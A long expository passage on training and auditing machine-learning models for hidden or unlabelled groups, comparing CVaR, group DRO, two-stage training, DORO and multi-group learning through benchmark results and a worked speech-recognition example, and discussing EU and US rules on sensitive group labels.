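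| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) | 67.9 (82.4) | 57.4 (92.6) |
| Example-level CVaR | 75.9 (96.0) | 64.4 (82.5) | 68.0 (82.0) | 60.5 (92.5) |
| Two-stage training | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 72.6 (78.6) | 69.3 (91.1) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) | 69.9 (88.9) |

CVaR closed 18% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO on Waterbirds, 41% on CelebA, 25% on CivilComments and about 1% on MultiNLI. Its largest gain was on CelebA, where it lowered average accuracy by 13 points. Group DRO gained far more there and lowered average accuracy by less than 3 points. The CivilComments results are weaker evidence about groups, because simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO.

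The paper's two-stage method also uses no group labels for the training examples, though the experimenters tuned every method on validation data that had them. The method first trains a model on average loss for a limited time and lists the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a new model on the same data, with each listed example repeated many times. The list stays fixed during this second stage, whereas CVaR training recalculates the tail at every step.

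To see why the results differed so much, the experimenters checked how many examples from the group that average-loss training did worst on were in CVaR's tail. On Waterbirds, where this group is waterbirds on land, CVaR's best setting was α = 0.2. The group makes up only about 1% of the training pictures, so the ceiling didn't cover it. During training, its pictures made up between 1% and 10% of the tail, and at some points the tail contained only a fifth of them. The two-stage method's list contained almost nine-tenths of the group's pictures throughout.

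CelebA is a fairer test of the guarantee. The best α was 0.00852, which matches the share of blond men, the worst-served group, in the training data, so the guarantee applied to them. The tail was the same size as the group but contained only 13% of its members, so photographs of other people must have filled about 87% of the tail. On MultiNLI, where α was 0.5, the worst-served group's share of the tail shrank steadily during training.

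The worst-served group was also a minority of the two-stage list. On CelebA, blond men made up only 9% of the list, but 95% of them were on it. Including nearly the whole group seems to have mattered more than excluding everyone else. When the experimenters replaced each listed Waterbirds picture with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the mix of groups on the list matters but the particular examples hardly do.

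Keeping the list fixed also mattered. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when the program updated the list every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% when it did so every 50. A developer applying the method to the speech example could train model A first, list the six requests with a loss of 5 and count each of them three times. The total losses would then be 106 for A, 98 for E, 88 for U and 90 for G. The developer would therefore choose U, which lowers the loss from 5 to 3 for both Ana and the minority.

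The two-stage method assumes that a briefly trained model will fail on the hidden group and succeed on most other examples. This is plausible when a shortcut fails for the hidden group, as in these benchmarks. If the first model's errors were mostly mislabelled examples, the second stage would repeat those instead.

### Ungrammatical sentences and difficult topics

In language modelling, the worst training examples may be text that nobody wants a model to imitate. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy example of six sentences, two from reviews and four from news, one of which is ungrammatical and very rare. Average-loss training gives the rare reviews a low probability. CVaR over sentences, with a small enough α, gives all six sentences the same probability, including the ungrammatical one.

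Oren and colleagues trained language models on mixtures of Yelp restaurant reviews and news sentences, then tested them on reviews alone. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32, and average-loss training on a mixture with 10% reviews raised it to 43. CVaR over sentences did far worse, with a perplexity above 80 at α = 0.2 for every mixture. They attribute this to a tail that can consist entirely of broken sentences, unlike any text a user would supply.

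They made two changes. A clustering program sorted the sentences into ten topics, and CVaR compared the topics' average losses rather than those of single sentences. They also corrected each loss for the topic's difficulty:

corrected loss = the model's loss − the loss of the best possible model for that topic

News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews even for an ideal model, because the next word is more uncertain. Without the correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, where little improvement was possible. The correction used a simple word-pair model, fitted to each topic, to estimate the unavoidable part of the loss. With both changes, perplexity on the restaurant reviews was 5.5 points lower than under average-loss training. On hotel reviews from another site, which the training data didn't include, it was 4 points lower.

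The same correction removes model E's advantage in the speech example. If the best possible loss for each kind of request is the lowest that any of the four models achieves, it is 4 for hard majority requests, 3 for Ana's, 0 for ordinary requests and 2 for the minority's. The four largest excess losses under E are then the minority's, at 2 each. Under G, the four largest are 3 for each of Ana's two requests and 1 for each of the next two, which also average 2. CVaR at α = 0.2 is therefore 2 for both models after the correction, compared with 4 for E and 5.5 for G before it.

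For people, it is less clear what counts as unavoidable. If a dialect is hard to recognize only because there are few recordings of it, a baseline model fitted to those recordings will do badly too, and the correction will treat some of the error as unavoidable even though more recordings could have prevented it. There is also a moral objection. A speaker whose speech no available model recognizes well is still badly served, and a principle that gives priority to the worst off wouldn't ordinarily discount her loss for that reason.

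### Discarding the outliers

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how far outliers explain the poor results of example-level robust training. They trained models on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and measured accuracy for four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, models trained with CVaR or the chi-square objective had lower average and worst-group accuracy than those trained on average loss, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

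They then trained a model on average loss, removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining records, robust training was stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set, average-loss training did only slightly worse, while both robust methods became unstable and inaccurate again. This is good evidence that label errors can ruin example-level training, but weaker evidence that the removed records were errors. The researchers chose these records, a fifth of the data, by high loss alone, and concede that the procedure may discard valid records.

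At each training step, Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), discards the fraction ε of the batch with the highest losses and calculates the robust objective on the rest. It assumes that at most a fraction ε of the training data are outliers, which may come from any source, and that every hidden group makes up at least a fraction α of the clean data. They report that DORO made robust training more accurate and stable on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments.

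In the speech example, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.2, the program discards the six highest losses and averages the worst fifth of the rest. Models A and E then score 4, U scores 3 and G scores 2. G wins, which gives the minority its best model, but only because the six requests discarded under G are Ana's two and the four hard majority ones. If none of those recordings was faulty, the developers have stopped counting Ana's complaint. A program that started from model A would instead discard Ana's two requests and all four of the minority's, which have the highest losses under A. Discarding by loss helps a hidden group only if the current model already does better on that group than on the outliers.

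*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also raises technical objections to DORO. The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and its rule for discarding examples can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. Its theory also makes unusual assumptions about the losses, which can lead to weaker guarantees than standard robust statistics provides.

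### Shifts in the inputs alone

Duchi and colleagues keep every example but replace its observed loss in CVaR with the expected loss for its input, averaged over the labels that the input might have received. The rest of the dual formula is unchanged.

Suppose 5% of a set of equally clear recordings have wrong transcripts, assigned at random, and the model's loss is 6 on those and 0 on the others. Example-level CVaR at α = 0.05 is 6, because the wrong transcripts fill the tail. The new objective gives the expected loss on each recording, 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, because its adversary can shift only the mix of inputs and so can't single out the wrong transcripts. It still limits the average loss of groups that differ in their inputs, for instance in how they pronounce words.

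The expected loss on an input is easy to estimate if several people have labelled it. When each input belongs to a different person, it has only one label, so Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses. The number of examples needed for a given guarantee then grows very quickly with the number of input features. In one version with ten features, halving the error term takes about 2,000 times as much data. The procedure did much better in their experiments than this rate suggests, and they think the guarantee is too pessimistic.

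The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in every group. Duchi and colleagues consider this reasonable when people produce the labels from the inputs, as a transcriber does from a recording. The assumption probably fails for predictions of reoffending. If the input is the type of crime and the data don't record income or location, people with the same input may reoffend at different rates in different racial groups. The expected loss then averages over the groups and can hide a high loss in one of them. Duchi and colleagues offer an extension that allows for such unmeasured factors, but the ceiling becomes looser as those factors matter more.

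### An adversary that must find a pattern

Preethi Lahoti and colleagues introduced adversarially reweighted learning in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). The method trains two models against each other. One learns the task from weighted examples. The other assigns each example's weight based on its features and correct answer, and is trained to make the first model's weighted loss as high as possible.

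The CVaR adversary can put weight on any examples, whether or not they have anything in common. The second model here has to calculate its weights from the data, so it can raise the weight of scattered examples only if it can learn to recognize them. The method therefore assumes that the hidden group is recognizable from features and answers. A dialect audible in the recordings may meet this condition, but a group whose members look like everybody else in the data doesn't, even if the model performs badly on them.

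Mislabelled examples can still get large weights. One likely reason is that the second model sees the labels as well as the features, so it may learn to detect mismatches between them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, warn that giving mislabelled examples large weights can severely worsen fairness.

### Blind Pareto fairness

Even without outliers, example-level CVaR can also leave people outside the tail worse off for no benefit to anyone, because it excludes every loss below the threshold. Martinez and colleagues proposed blind Pareto fairness in 2021. It minimizes the highest risk of any group above a chosen size, but allows only Pareto efficient models, those for which no other model does better for some group without doing worse for another.

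Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, obtain nearly the same result by adding a little of the average loss:

objective = (1 − ε) × CVaR + ε × average loss

The weight ε is a different setting from the ε in DORO. At ε = 0 the objective is plain CVaR, and at ε = 1 it is average-loss training. Even a small positive ε penalizes harm to people outside the tail that doesn't benefit those in it.

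The method assumes only a minimum group size, and Papadaki and colleagues note that the worst-served set of examples may not match any conventional demographic group. The method therefore doesn't help when the examples with the highest loss come mostly from outside the disadvantaged group. In the speech example, with α = 0.2, model E has the lowest score for ε up to about 0.83, and model A has the lowest score above that. Model G, which is best for the minority, never has the lowest score.

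If the minimum group size is too small, the best available model gives every answer the same probability. With two possible answers and the usual logarithmic loss, its loss is 0.69 on every example, so no group can do worse, but the model is useless to everyone.

### Gradients and recent comparisons

Some newer methods use both an example's loss and how training on it would change the model. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, object to giving an example more weight merely because its loss is high, since training on an example with a high loss but a zero gradient doesn't change the model. They calculate the gradient for the worst share α of examples as a whole, and give more weight to examples whose own gradients agree more closely with it. An example outside the worst share can then count if training on it would help those inside. A variant also uses the gradients to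 identify and remove likely outliers.

Their method still needs the size of the smallest group, but they show how to estimate it without learning for certain who belongs. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a share β of the answers is "yes", the group's share is about 2β − 1/2, so 30% "yes" answers imply a group of 10%.

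Luo and colleagues use gradients to spread weight among similar examples. A second model assigns initial weights, as in adversarially reweighted learning, but each example's final weight combines the weights of the examples with the most similar gradients. This prevents a mislabelled example with few close neighbours from getting a very large weight, but still allows large weights for a group on which the model errs in a similar way. The method assumes that members of a hidden group have similar gradients, which is likely if they share both features and a type of error. It protects less against systematic mislabelling, because examples with the same labelling error may also have similar gradients.

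Luo and colleagues report that their method was fairer, more accurate and more resistant to noise than five others on three public data sets. Li, Yao and colleagues also report better results than existing methods on standard fairness data. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the inventors of one method ran the comparison, as they did in the experiments with DORO and two-stage training. The methods also make different assumptions about the hidden group, so success on a data set that satisfies one assumption is little evidence that a method will work for a group that violates it.

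Plain example-level CVaR is the least convincing of these methods for protecting disadvantaged groups. It assumes nothing about a group except its size, but the benchmarks show that its guarantee can hold even when the worst examples come mostly from other groups. If a developer has reason to think that a dialect is recognizable in the recordings, or that a briefly trained model will fail on it, a method that uses that information has a better chance of protecting its speakers. Measuring whether the dialect's error rate has fallen still requires dialect labels for at least some recordings.

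## Where group labels come from and what happens when they are missing or wrong

Building and auditing a speech recognizer may require dialect labels at three stages. Group DRO uses them during training to calculate each group's risk. After training several models, developers use the labels to choose settings such as the CVaR level α or the number of passes through the data. An auditor then uses them to check whether the finished system serves speakers of a given dialect any better.

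The European Union's AI Act divides data in the same way. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, training data are for fitting the system's learnable parameters, validation data are for tuning its other settings, and testing data are for evaluating it independently before it goes on the market. The developer's validation examples are a poor substitute for the auditor's, because the developer has already picked the settings that did best on them.

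Researchers usually call a method label-free if it uses no group labels in training. It may still need them for tuning, and researchers almost always need them to show that it works. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* lists many methods for data with no demographic records. For most of them, the evaluation used worst-group accuracy or differences in outcomes between groups, both of which require group labels.

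### What labels are worth in tuning

*Just Train Twice* measures how much three such methods depend on group labels for tuning. The methods are example-level CVaR, the paper's own two-stage method, and Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the real one and gives more weight to examples on which the biased model has high loss. The paper tunes each method once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

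| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example-level CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Two-stage training | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned on average accuracy, all three had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary average-loss training tuned with group labels, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. On these two data sets, a developer would have served the worst group better by using ordinary training and a small validation set with group labels than by using any of the three methods without group labels.

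Tuning on average accuracy tended to select weaker regularization and more passes through the data, which let a network memorize its training examples. The two-stage method is also sensitive to how long its first model trains. On Waterbirds, it did well when that model trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse outside that range. A developer who sees only average accuracy cannot directly tell what the good range is.

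Tuning can undo the benefit of a training method. In the speech example, suppose one label-free method produced models A, E, U and G at four settings. A developer who compares them by average loss will choose A, under which the minority has a loss of 5, even though its loss under G is only 2.

Tuning needs far fewer group labels than training does. On Waterbirds, the two-stage method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% when tuned on the full validation set, and 84.0%, 86.9% and 76.0% when tuned on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of it. So 119 labelled pictures were enough, but half as many were not. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with the full set, a fifth and a tenth, and 82.2% with a twentieth, which was 993 photographs. Group DRO needs group labels for all 162,770 CelebA training photographs.

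The CelebA result may be partly luck. If blond men were as rare in the validation data as in the training data, the smallest validation set contained only eight or nine of them, and each one changed the measured accuracy by more than 11 points. An estimate that rough is enough to rule out very bad settings but not to choose among good ones. The developer also has to know which groups to label, and *Just Train Twice* leaves open whether such methods would work if the developer labelled the wrong ones.

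### When some labels are wrong

Developers who can't ask people about their dialect may guess it with a classifier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users belong to a minority and the classifier labels 90% of each group correctly. It labels 90 minority users as minority, but also 90 of the 900 majority users, so half of the people with that label don't belong to the group.

If the labelling errors have nothing to do with how well the recognizer serves people, they shrink the gap that an auditor sees:

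measured gap = (m − k) × true gap

Here m is the share of people labelled minority who really are, and k is the share of people labelled majority who are really minority. In the example, m is 0.5 and k is 10/820, or about 0.01. If the recognizer gets 20% of minority requests and 10% of majority requests wrong, the auditor measures error rates of about 15% and 10%, so labels that are 90% accurate halve the measured gap.

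If the labelling errors do depend on how well the recognizer works for each person, the measured risk can be further from the truth. Suppose each user has a loss between 0 and 1, and the 180 people labelled minority have an average loss of 0.1, or 18 in total. In the worst case, all of that loss falls on real minority members, and the 10 members whom the classifier missed have a loss of 1 each. The group's true risk is then (18 + 10)/100 = 0.28, nearly three times the measured risk.

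Wrong labels can also change which model group DRO selects. Suppose the developers of the speech recognizer mix up two users, labelling a minority user as majority and a majority user with two ordinary requests as minority. Under model A, the labelled minority now has losses of 5, 5, 0 and 0, an average of 2.5, and the labelled majority averages 36/16 = 2.25. The worst-group risk is 2.5 for A and E and 2.75 for U and G. Group DRO chose G with correct labels, but now A and E tie for first, and these are the two models that perform worst on the real minority. The errors bring the groups' average losses closer together. If the labels were completely random, each group's expected risk would equal the overall average, and group DRO would tend to choose the same model as average-loss training.

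Labelling errors can also make a gap look too large. A classifier that labels dialect from recordings will probably identify the strongest accents most reliably, and the speech recognizer may make the most errors on those same speakers. The labelled group's risk would then be higher than that of the dialect's speakers as a whole, and training would concentrate on the strongest accents and neglect the milder ones. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that a weak substitute for the real attribute can lead to under- or overestimates of bias. Some of the methods it lists take the classifier's confidence into account. Another uses active learning to select the people whose labels would be most informative to collect.

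### Groups that a program finds for itself

Sometimes nobody knows that a group exists. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) describes a concern that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues raised about medical images. Some aggressive lung cancers are less common than other types, so a cancer detector could have high overall accuracy even if most of the cancers it misses are aggressive. In 2020 Sohoni and colleagues proposed sorting such data into clusters of similar examples and training as if the clusters were the true groups.

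Clustering needs no labels, but it finds whatever differences are most prominent in the data. In a set of speech recordings, these might be differences between microphones or between quiet and noisy rooms. Robust training over those clusters could still be useful, but it would not specifically protect speakers of a minority dialect.

Other methods infer groups from a first model's errors. One by Creager and colleagues uses the errors to assign group labels, then trains a second model to be unaffected by those labels. The two-stage method also separates the examples the first model got wrong from the rest. The list of errors contained 67% of the worst-served group on MultiNLI and 97% on CivilComments, but that group made up only 2% and 8% of the list, respectively. If the list were used to label the worst-served group, more than nine in ten of those labels would be wrong.

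This can be an advantage for training, because accuracy may need to improve on several groups. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land were about 16 times as common on the list as in the training data, landbirds on water 7 times and waterbirds on water 2.4 times. Waterbirds on water fit the shortcut, yet removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. The experimenters suspect that this group matters because waterbirds are rare overall, making up 23% of the training pictures.

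An auditor can't use such a list to measure the first model's fairness, because the list contains only that model's errors. The model's error rate on the list would be 100% even if it served every social group equally well.

### Moving Ana

Two accurate ways of labelling people can put the same person in different groups. Suppose Ana speaks with the majority's regional accent but learned the language as an adult, as both minority users did. She belongs with the majority if the label records region and with the minority if it records first language.

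With Ana in the minority's group, all six minority requests have a loss of 5 under model A, 4 under E and 3 under U. Under G, the original four have a loss of 2 and Ana's two have a loss of 6, so the average is (8 + 12)/6 ≈ 3.33. The majority has a lower risk than the minority under every model, so these minority averages are the worst-group risks, and group DRO now selects U instead of G.

Ana's loss falls from 6 to 3, while that of the original minority users rises from 2 to 3, so she has a reason to join their group and they have a reason to keep her out. More data about their speech won't settle which label to use. If both kinds of failure occur because the training recordings contain few people who learned the language as adults, first language is the better label, because it corresponds to the cause. But the developers would have to investigate that cause before choosing a label, and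 in practice they may use whichever one the company already has.

### Combinations of attributes

Labels for age and dialect together can reveal a gap that neither reveals alone. Suppose a recognizer's users divide equally into younger and older speakers of two dialects, with these error rates:

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority dialect | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Majority dialect | 5% | 25% | 15% |
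| Both dialects | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The recognizer mishears younger speakers of the minority dialect and older speakers of the majority dialect five times as often as everyone else, but an auditor who compares only the dialects, or only the age groups, finds no difference. Group DRO over dialects would have no group to prioritize, because the two dialects have equal risks.

In 2018, Kearns and colleagues studied fairness across many, possibly infinitely many, groups that may overlap. According to Tosh and Hsu, the algorithm from that work combines several classifiers so that the combination meets certain fairness conditions for every group and is nearly as accurate as the best combination that does. This guarantee requires limits on the complexity of the groups and classifiers, and a way to solve a classification problem in which some errors count more than others.

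Group DRO doesn't handle overlap so readily. *Just Train Twice* couldn't apply it directly to the sixteen overlapping groups in CivilComments, so it used four groups for training instead, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of the identities. A comment about Muslims was therefore in the same training group as a comment about Christians with the same toxicity label.

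Giving every combination of attributes its own group removes the overlap, but the number of groups grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups. A test set of 100,000 people would average 98 per group, and some groups would have hardly any. If the groups were equal in size and the true error rate were 15% for everybody, chance alone would very probably put the worst group's measured error rate above 25%.

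### Many overlapping groups at once

Multi-group learning, which Rothblum and Yona formalized in 2021, allows groups to overlap and compares each one with what is achievable for it. The developer supplies a list of groups and a set of reference models, and looks for a predictor f such that

f's risk on group g ≤ the lowest risk of any reference model on g + ε, for every group g,

where ε is a small allowance for error.

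In the speech example, with A, E, U and G as the reference models, the lowest risk is 2 for the minority (under G) and 1.625 for the majority (under A). No single model achieves both. Tosh and Hsu therefore use decision lists, which apply different models to different groups. One such list could use G for minority speakers and A for everyone else, which gives risks of 2 and 1.625. Group DRO selects G alone, which gives the majority a risk of 2.625.

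Groups can also be nested. If the list starts with "for Ana, use U", her risk falls from 5 to 3, and the risk of the majority group, which includes her, falls from 1.625 to 1.375. The average loss over all twenty requests is then 1.5, compared with 2.3 for the best single model. Much of the conflict between the four models came from having to use a single model for everybody.

This flexibility means the system needs each user's group membership while it is in use. Tosh and Hsu define a group as a set of possible inputs, so membership must be clear from the input. Group DRO uses group labels only in training. A speech recognizer with a decision list would have to ask users for their dialect or guess it from their speech, and a wrong guess would make it apply the wrong model.

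The standard is also relative to the reference models, so a predictor can satisfy the condition and still do badly on a dialect if every reference model does badly on it. The condition therefore protects a group from being sacrificed for others, but not from a general lack of suitable models or recordings.

Tosh and Hsu show how the allowance ε depends on the number and size of the groups. Their more complicated algorithm, which chooses randomly among predictors, has an allowance in proportion to

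√(log(number of models × number of groups) / number of examples in the group).

With 1,000 reference models, going from 10 groups to 10,000 raises the allowance by only about a third. But a group with a hundredth as many examples has an allowance ten times as large. Listing more groups therefore adds little to the allowance as long as each has plenty of examples. Combinations of attributes are difficult mainly because they define groups with few examples.

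Decision lists are easier to understand but have a weaker guarantee. The allowance is a cube root instead of a square root, and it grows as the smallest group's share of the data shrinks, so one tiny group weakens the guarantee for every group. With 1,000 models, 10,000 groups, and 100,000 examples in all, 100 of them in the smallest group, the allowance for a group of 10,000 examples is 0.04 under the complicated algorithm and 1.17 under the decision list, leaving out constant factors. Losses here can't exceed 1, so an allowance of 1.17 guarantees nothing, although decision lists may do better in practice than the worst case suggests.

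### Testing a thousand groups

An auditor looking for the largest gap between any group and the average faces the same shortage of data. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that when groups are equally common and the auditor samples at random, the number of people needed grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. They propose testing the average gap in the worst-served share of groups instead, a measure called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

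Their test compares pairs of people, so it doesn't need an accurate error rate for any single group. Two people from the same group are more likely to be misheard together than two people from anywhere in the population if errors are concentrated in certain groups, but not if every group has the same error rate.

Suppose the groups are of equal size, and people in a fifth of them are misheard 5% of the time and everyone else 50%, as in one of the simulations by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The overall rate is then 41%. Two people picked independently from the population would both be misheard with probability 0.41² ≈ 0.168. For two people from the same randomly chosen group, the probability is 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.8 × 0.5² ≈ 0.201. The difference, about 0.032, is the variance of the groups' rates. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this variance is at least the worst-served share multiplied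 by the square of CVaR, so a high CVaR always produces a detectable difference.

For a fixed share of groups and a large enough gap, the number of people an auditor needs grows no faster than the square root of the number of groups. If the auditor can choose which groups to sample, and no group is too large, the number needed doesn't depend on the number of groups.

The advantage over testing for the largest gap is clearest when there are very many groups. Ignoring constant factors, the random-sampling version needs fewer people only if the gap to be detected exceeds one divided by the cube root of the number of groups. That threshold is about 10 percentage points for 1,024 groups and 1 point for a million. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate, as a guide, how many groups an auditor can cover, they also count a test as reliable if it errs less than 45% of the time, which is barely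 better than a coin toss.

CVaR can also miss a severe problem in one group. Suppose one of 1,000 equal-sized groups has an error rate 50 points above the average, while the others are very close to it. CVaR over the worst quarter averages that gap over 250 groups, which gives about 0.2 points, so an auditor looking for gaps of 5 points could not expect the test to find it. A high CVaR does prove that at least one group has a gap at least as large as the CVaR, so a failed test is more informative than a passed one.

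### European and American rules on sensitive data

European Union law makes it hard to record some of the attributes developers most need. Data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health are "special categories of personal data", which have extra protection. A record of someone's dialect may also count if it reveals their ethnic origin.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act used to allow providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of all other AI systems and models and to deployers, the organizations that use them. The change took effect on 27 July 2026. It does not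 require these additional organizations to look for bias.

The processing must still be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed a simple necessity test, but lawmakers restored the stricter one, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EU's data-protection bodies had asked for the stricter test in a joint opinion in January 2026.

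Article 4a also restricts how developers can use group labels. They may use the labels only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, could not serve the same purpose effectively. They must limit access to the labels, may not pass them to other parties, and must delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Their records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

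The article refers to detecting and correcting bias but doesn't mention particular training methods. Group DRO is plausibly a way of correcting bias, but it needs a label for every training example. If a few hundred labels for tuning would achieve nearly the same result, a provider might struggle to show that the rest are strictly necessary. The benchmark results with small validation sets could therefore matter legally, though they come from pictures of birds and celebrities. The ban on passing labels to others may make outside audits harder. Once the labels are deleted, a provider that wants to check for a new gap may have to collect them again.

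American lending rules are stricter about asking for group labels. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits creditors from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex except in certain circumstances, according to a summary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2017). One exception covers certain loans secured by a home. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* says that creditors covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A mortgage lender may therefore have the labels it needs for an audit by race, while a credit card company usually has to guess them.

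A lender that has group labels might not be allowed to train with them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars creditors from considering attributes such as race "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. A model trained with group DRO doesn't receive an applicant's race as an input, but the race of earlier applicants influenced its parameters. Whether this counts as considering race is a legal question, and a cautious lender might avoid the method for that uncertainty alone.

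The CFPB has since reduced one incentive to look for gaps. Its final rule, effective 21 July 2026, removed references to disparate impact, the theory that a neutral policy can be discriminatory because of its effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree with the agency's reading of the Act. A separate rule narrowed the data that the CFPB had planned to collect on small-business lending, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*.

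### Privacy and the right not to say

One objection to group labels is privacy. A list of people's ethnicity or health conditions could be used to harm them if it leaked, and the people the developer wants to protect may have the most to lose. Some people also decline to give this information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* mentions job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other gender because they fear discrimination, and people who see no reason for the question in a health survey.

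These refusals also bias the data. If people who have faced discrimination are less willing to answer, the labelled members of a group are the ones who have fared better, and a system may look fairer than it is. Guessing the missing labels overrides the choice of everyone who refused, because a person who declined to state an ethnicity then has one on file, and it may be wrong.

A related objection is that people should be able to say for themselves which group they belong to. Racial categories change over time and from place to place, and appearance varies widely within each. For this reason, Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis systems, labelled skin type instead of race. This works when the fault is in how a camera or program handles skin, but less well for studying how a society treats people, because discrimination depends partly on how people identify and on how others see them.

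The usual reply is that nobody can audit a disparity without measuring it. A company that never records speakers' dialects can't discover that its recognizer fails on one of them, and speakers who complain will have only their own experience as evidence. The European Union accepts a version of this argument. To explain why Article 4a permits the processing, it calls bias detection and correction a "substantial public interest".

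This is a strong argument for having some labels but a much weaker one for labelling everybody. An audit of a few large groups needs only a sample of volunteers, and the auditor can store their labels separately from the company's main records. The case for labelling a whole training set depends on how much group DRO improves on the alternatives.

An auditor can estimate a gap in error rates even without knowing who belongs to the group. In the coin-flip survey described earlier for estimating a group's size, half of the people answer truthfully and the others answer "yes" or "no" at random. If the group makes up 20% of the population, 43% of those who answer "yes" belong to it, as do 8% of those who answer "no". By the formula for wrong labels, a true gap of 10 points in error rates then appears as 3.5 points. Because the auditor knows the coin's odds, they can correct for this by dividing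 by 0.35. The correction is sound if people follow the instructions, because the random answers don't depend on how somebody speaks, as a classifier's mistakes may.

The auditor needs nearly six times as many people to get the same precision as with true labels. That may be feasible for one large dialect group, but hardly for a thousand combinations of attributes.

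## May one person's low loss make up for another's high loss?

Even with accurate group labels, group DRO compares averages over people, which let one person's low loss cancel another's high one. Suppose the developers change model G so that both of Ana's requests have a loss of 11 instead of 6, and the ten ordinary majority requests have a loss of 0 instead of 1. The majority's losses still add up to 42 and its risk is still 2.625, so group DRO scores the two versions the same. A worst-user objective lets losses offset each other only among one person's own requests, so other people's lower losses could not make up for Ana's higher ones.

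### Inequality between groups and inside them

Economists who study incomes have long separated inequality between groups from inequality inside them. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply the same separation to classifiers. They first give each person a benefit:

benefit = predicted label − deserved label + 1

A label of 1 means the desirable outcome, such as a loan, and 0 means a refusal. Anyone who gets the outcome they deserve has a benefit of 1, an applicant who is wrongly refused has a benefit of 0, and one who gets a loan undeservedly has a benefit of 2. The method treats the labels in the data as the truth about what people deserve, which is a strong assumption in lending and a stronger one in criminal justice.

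They then measure how unequal the benefits are with a generalized entropy index. The version in their experiments is

index = (1/2n)·Σ[(bᵢ/μ)² − 1],

where bᵢ is person i's benefit, n is the number of people and μ is the mean benefit. The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. It falls whenever some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order.

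For any partition into groups, the index splits exactly into two parts:

within groups = Σ (nₖ/n)·(μₖ/μ)²·indexₖ

between groups = ½·Σ (nₖ/n)·[(μₖ/μ)² − 1]

Here nₖ, μₖ and indexₖ are the size, mean benefit and index of group k. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's mean benefit. Some well-known measures, including the Gini coefficient, cannot be split exactly in this way.

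Speicher and colleagues illustrate the index with ten applicants in three groups. One classifier misclassifies four applicants, and its groups have mean benefits of 1, 1.25 and 0.75. Its total inequality is 0.2, of which 0.025 is between groups and 0.175 within them. Another classifier misclassifies six applicants, but every group has a mean benefit of 1, so its total inequality of 0.3 is all within groups. An auditor who compared only the group means would prefer the second classifier, even though it makes more errors and has higher total inequality.

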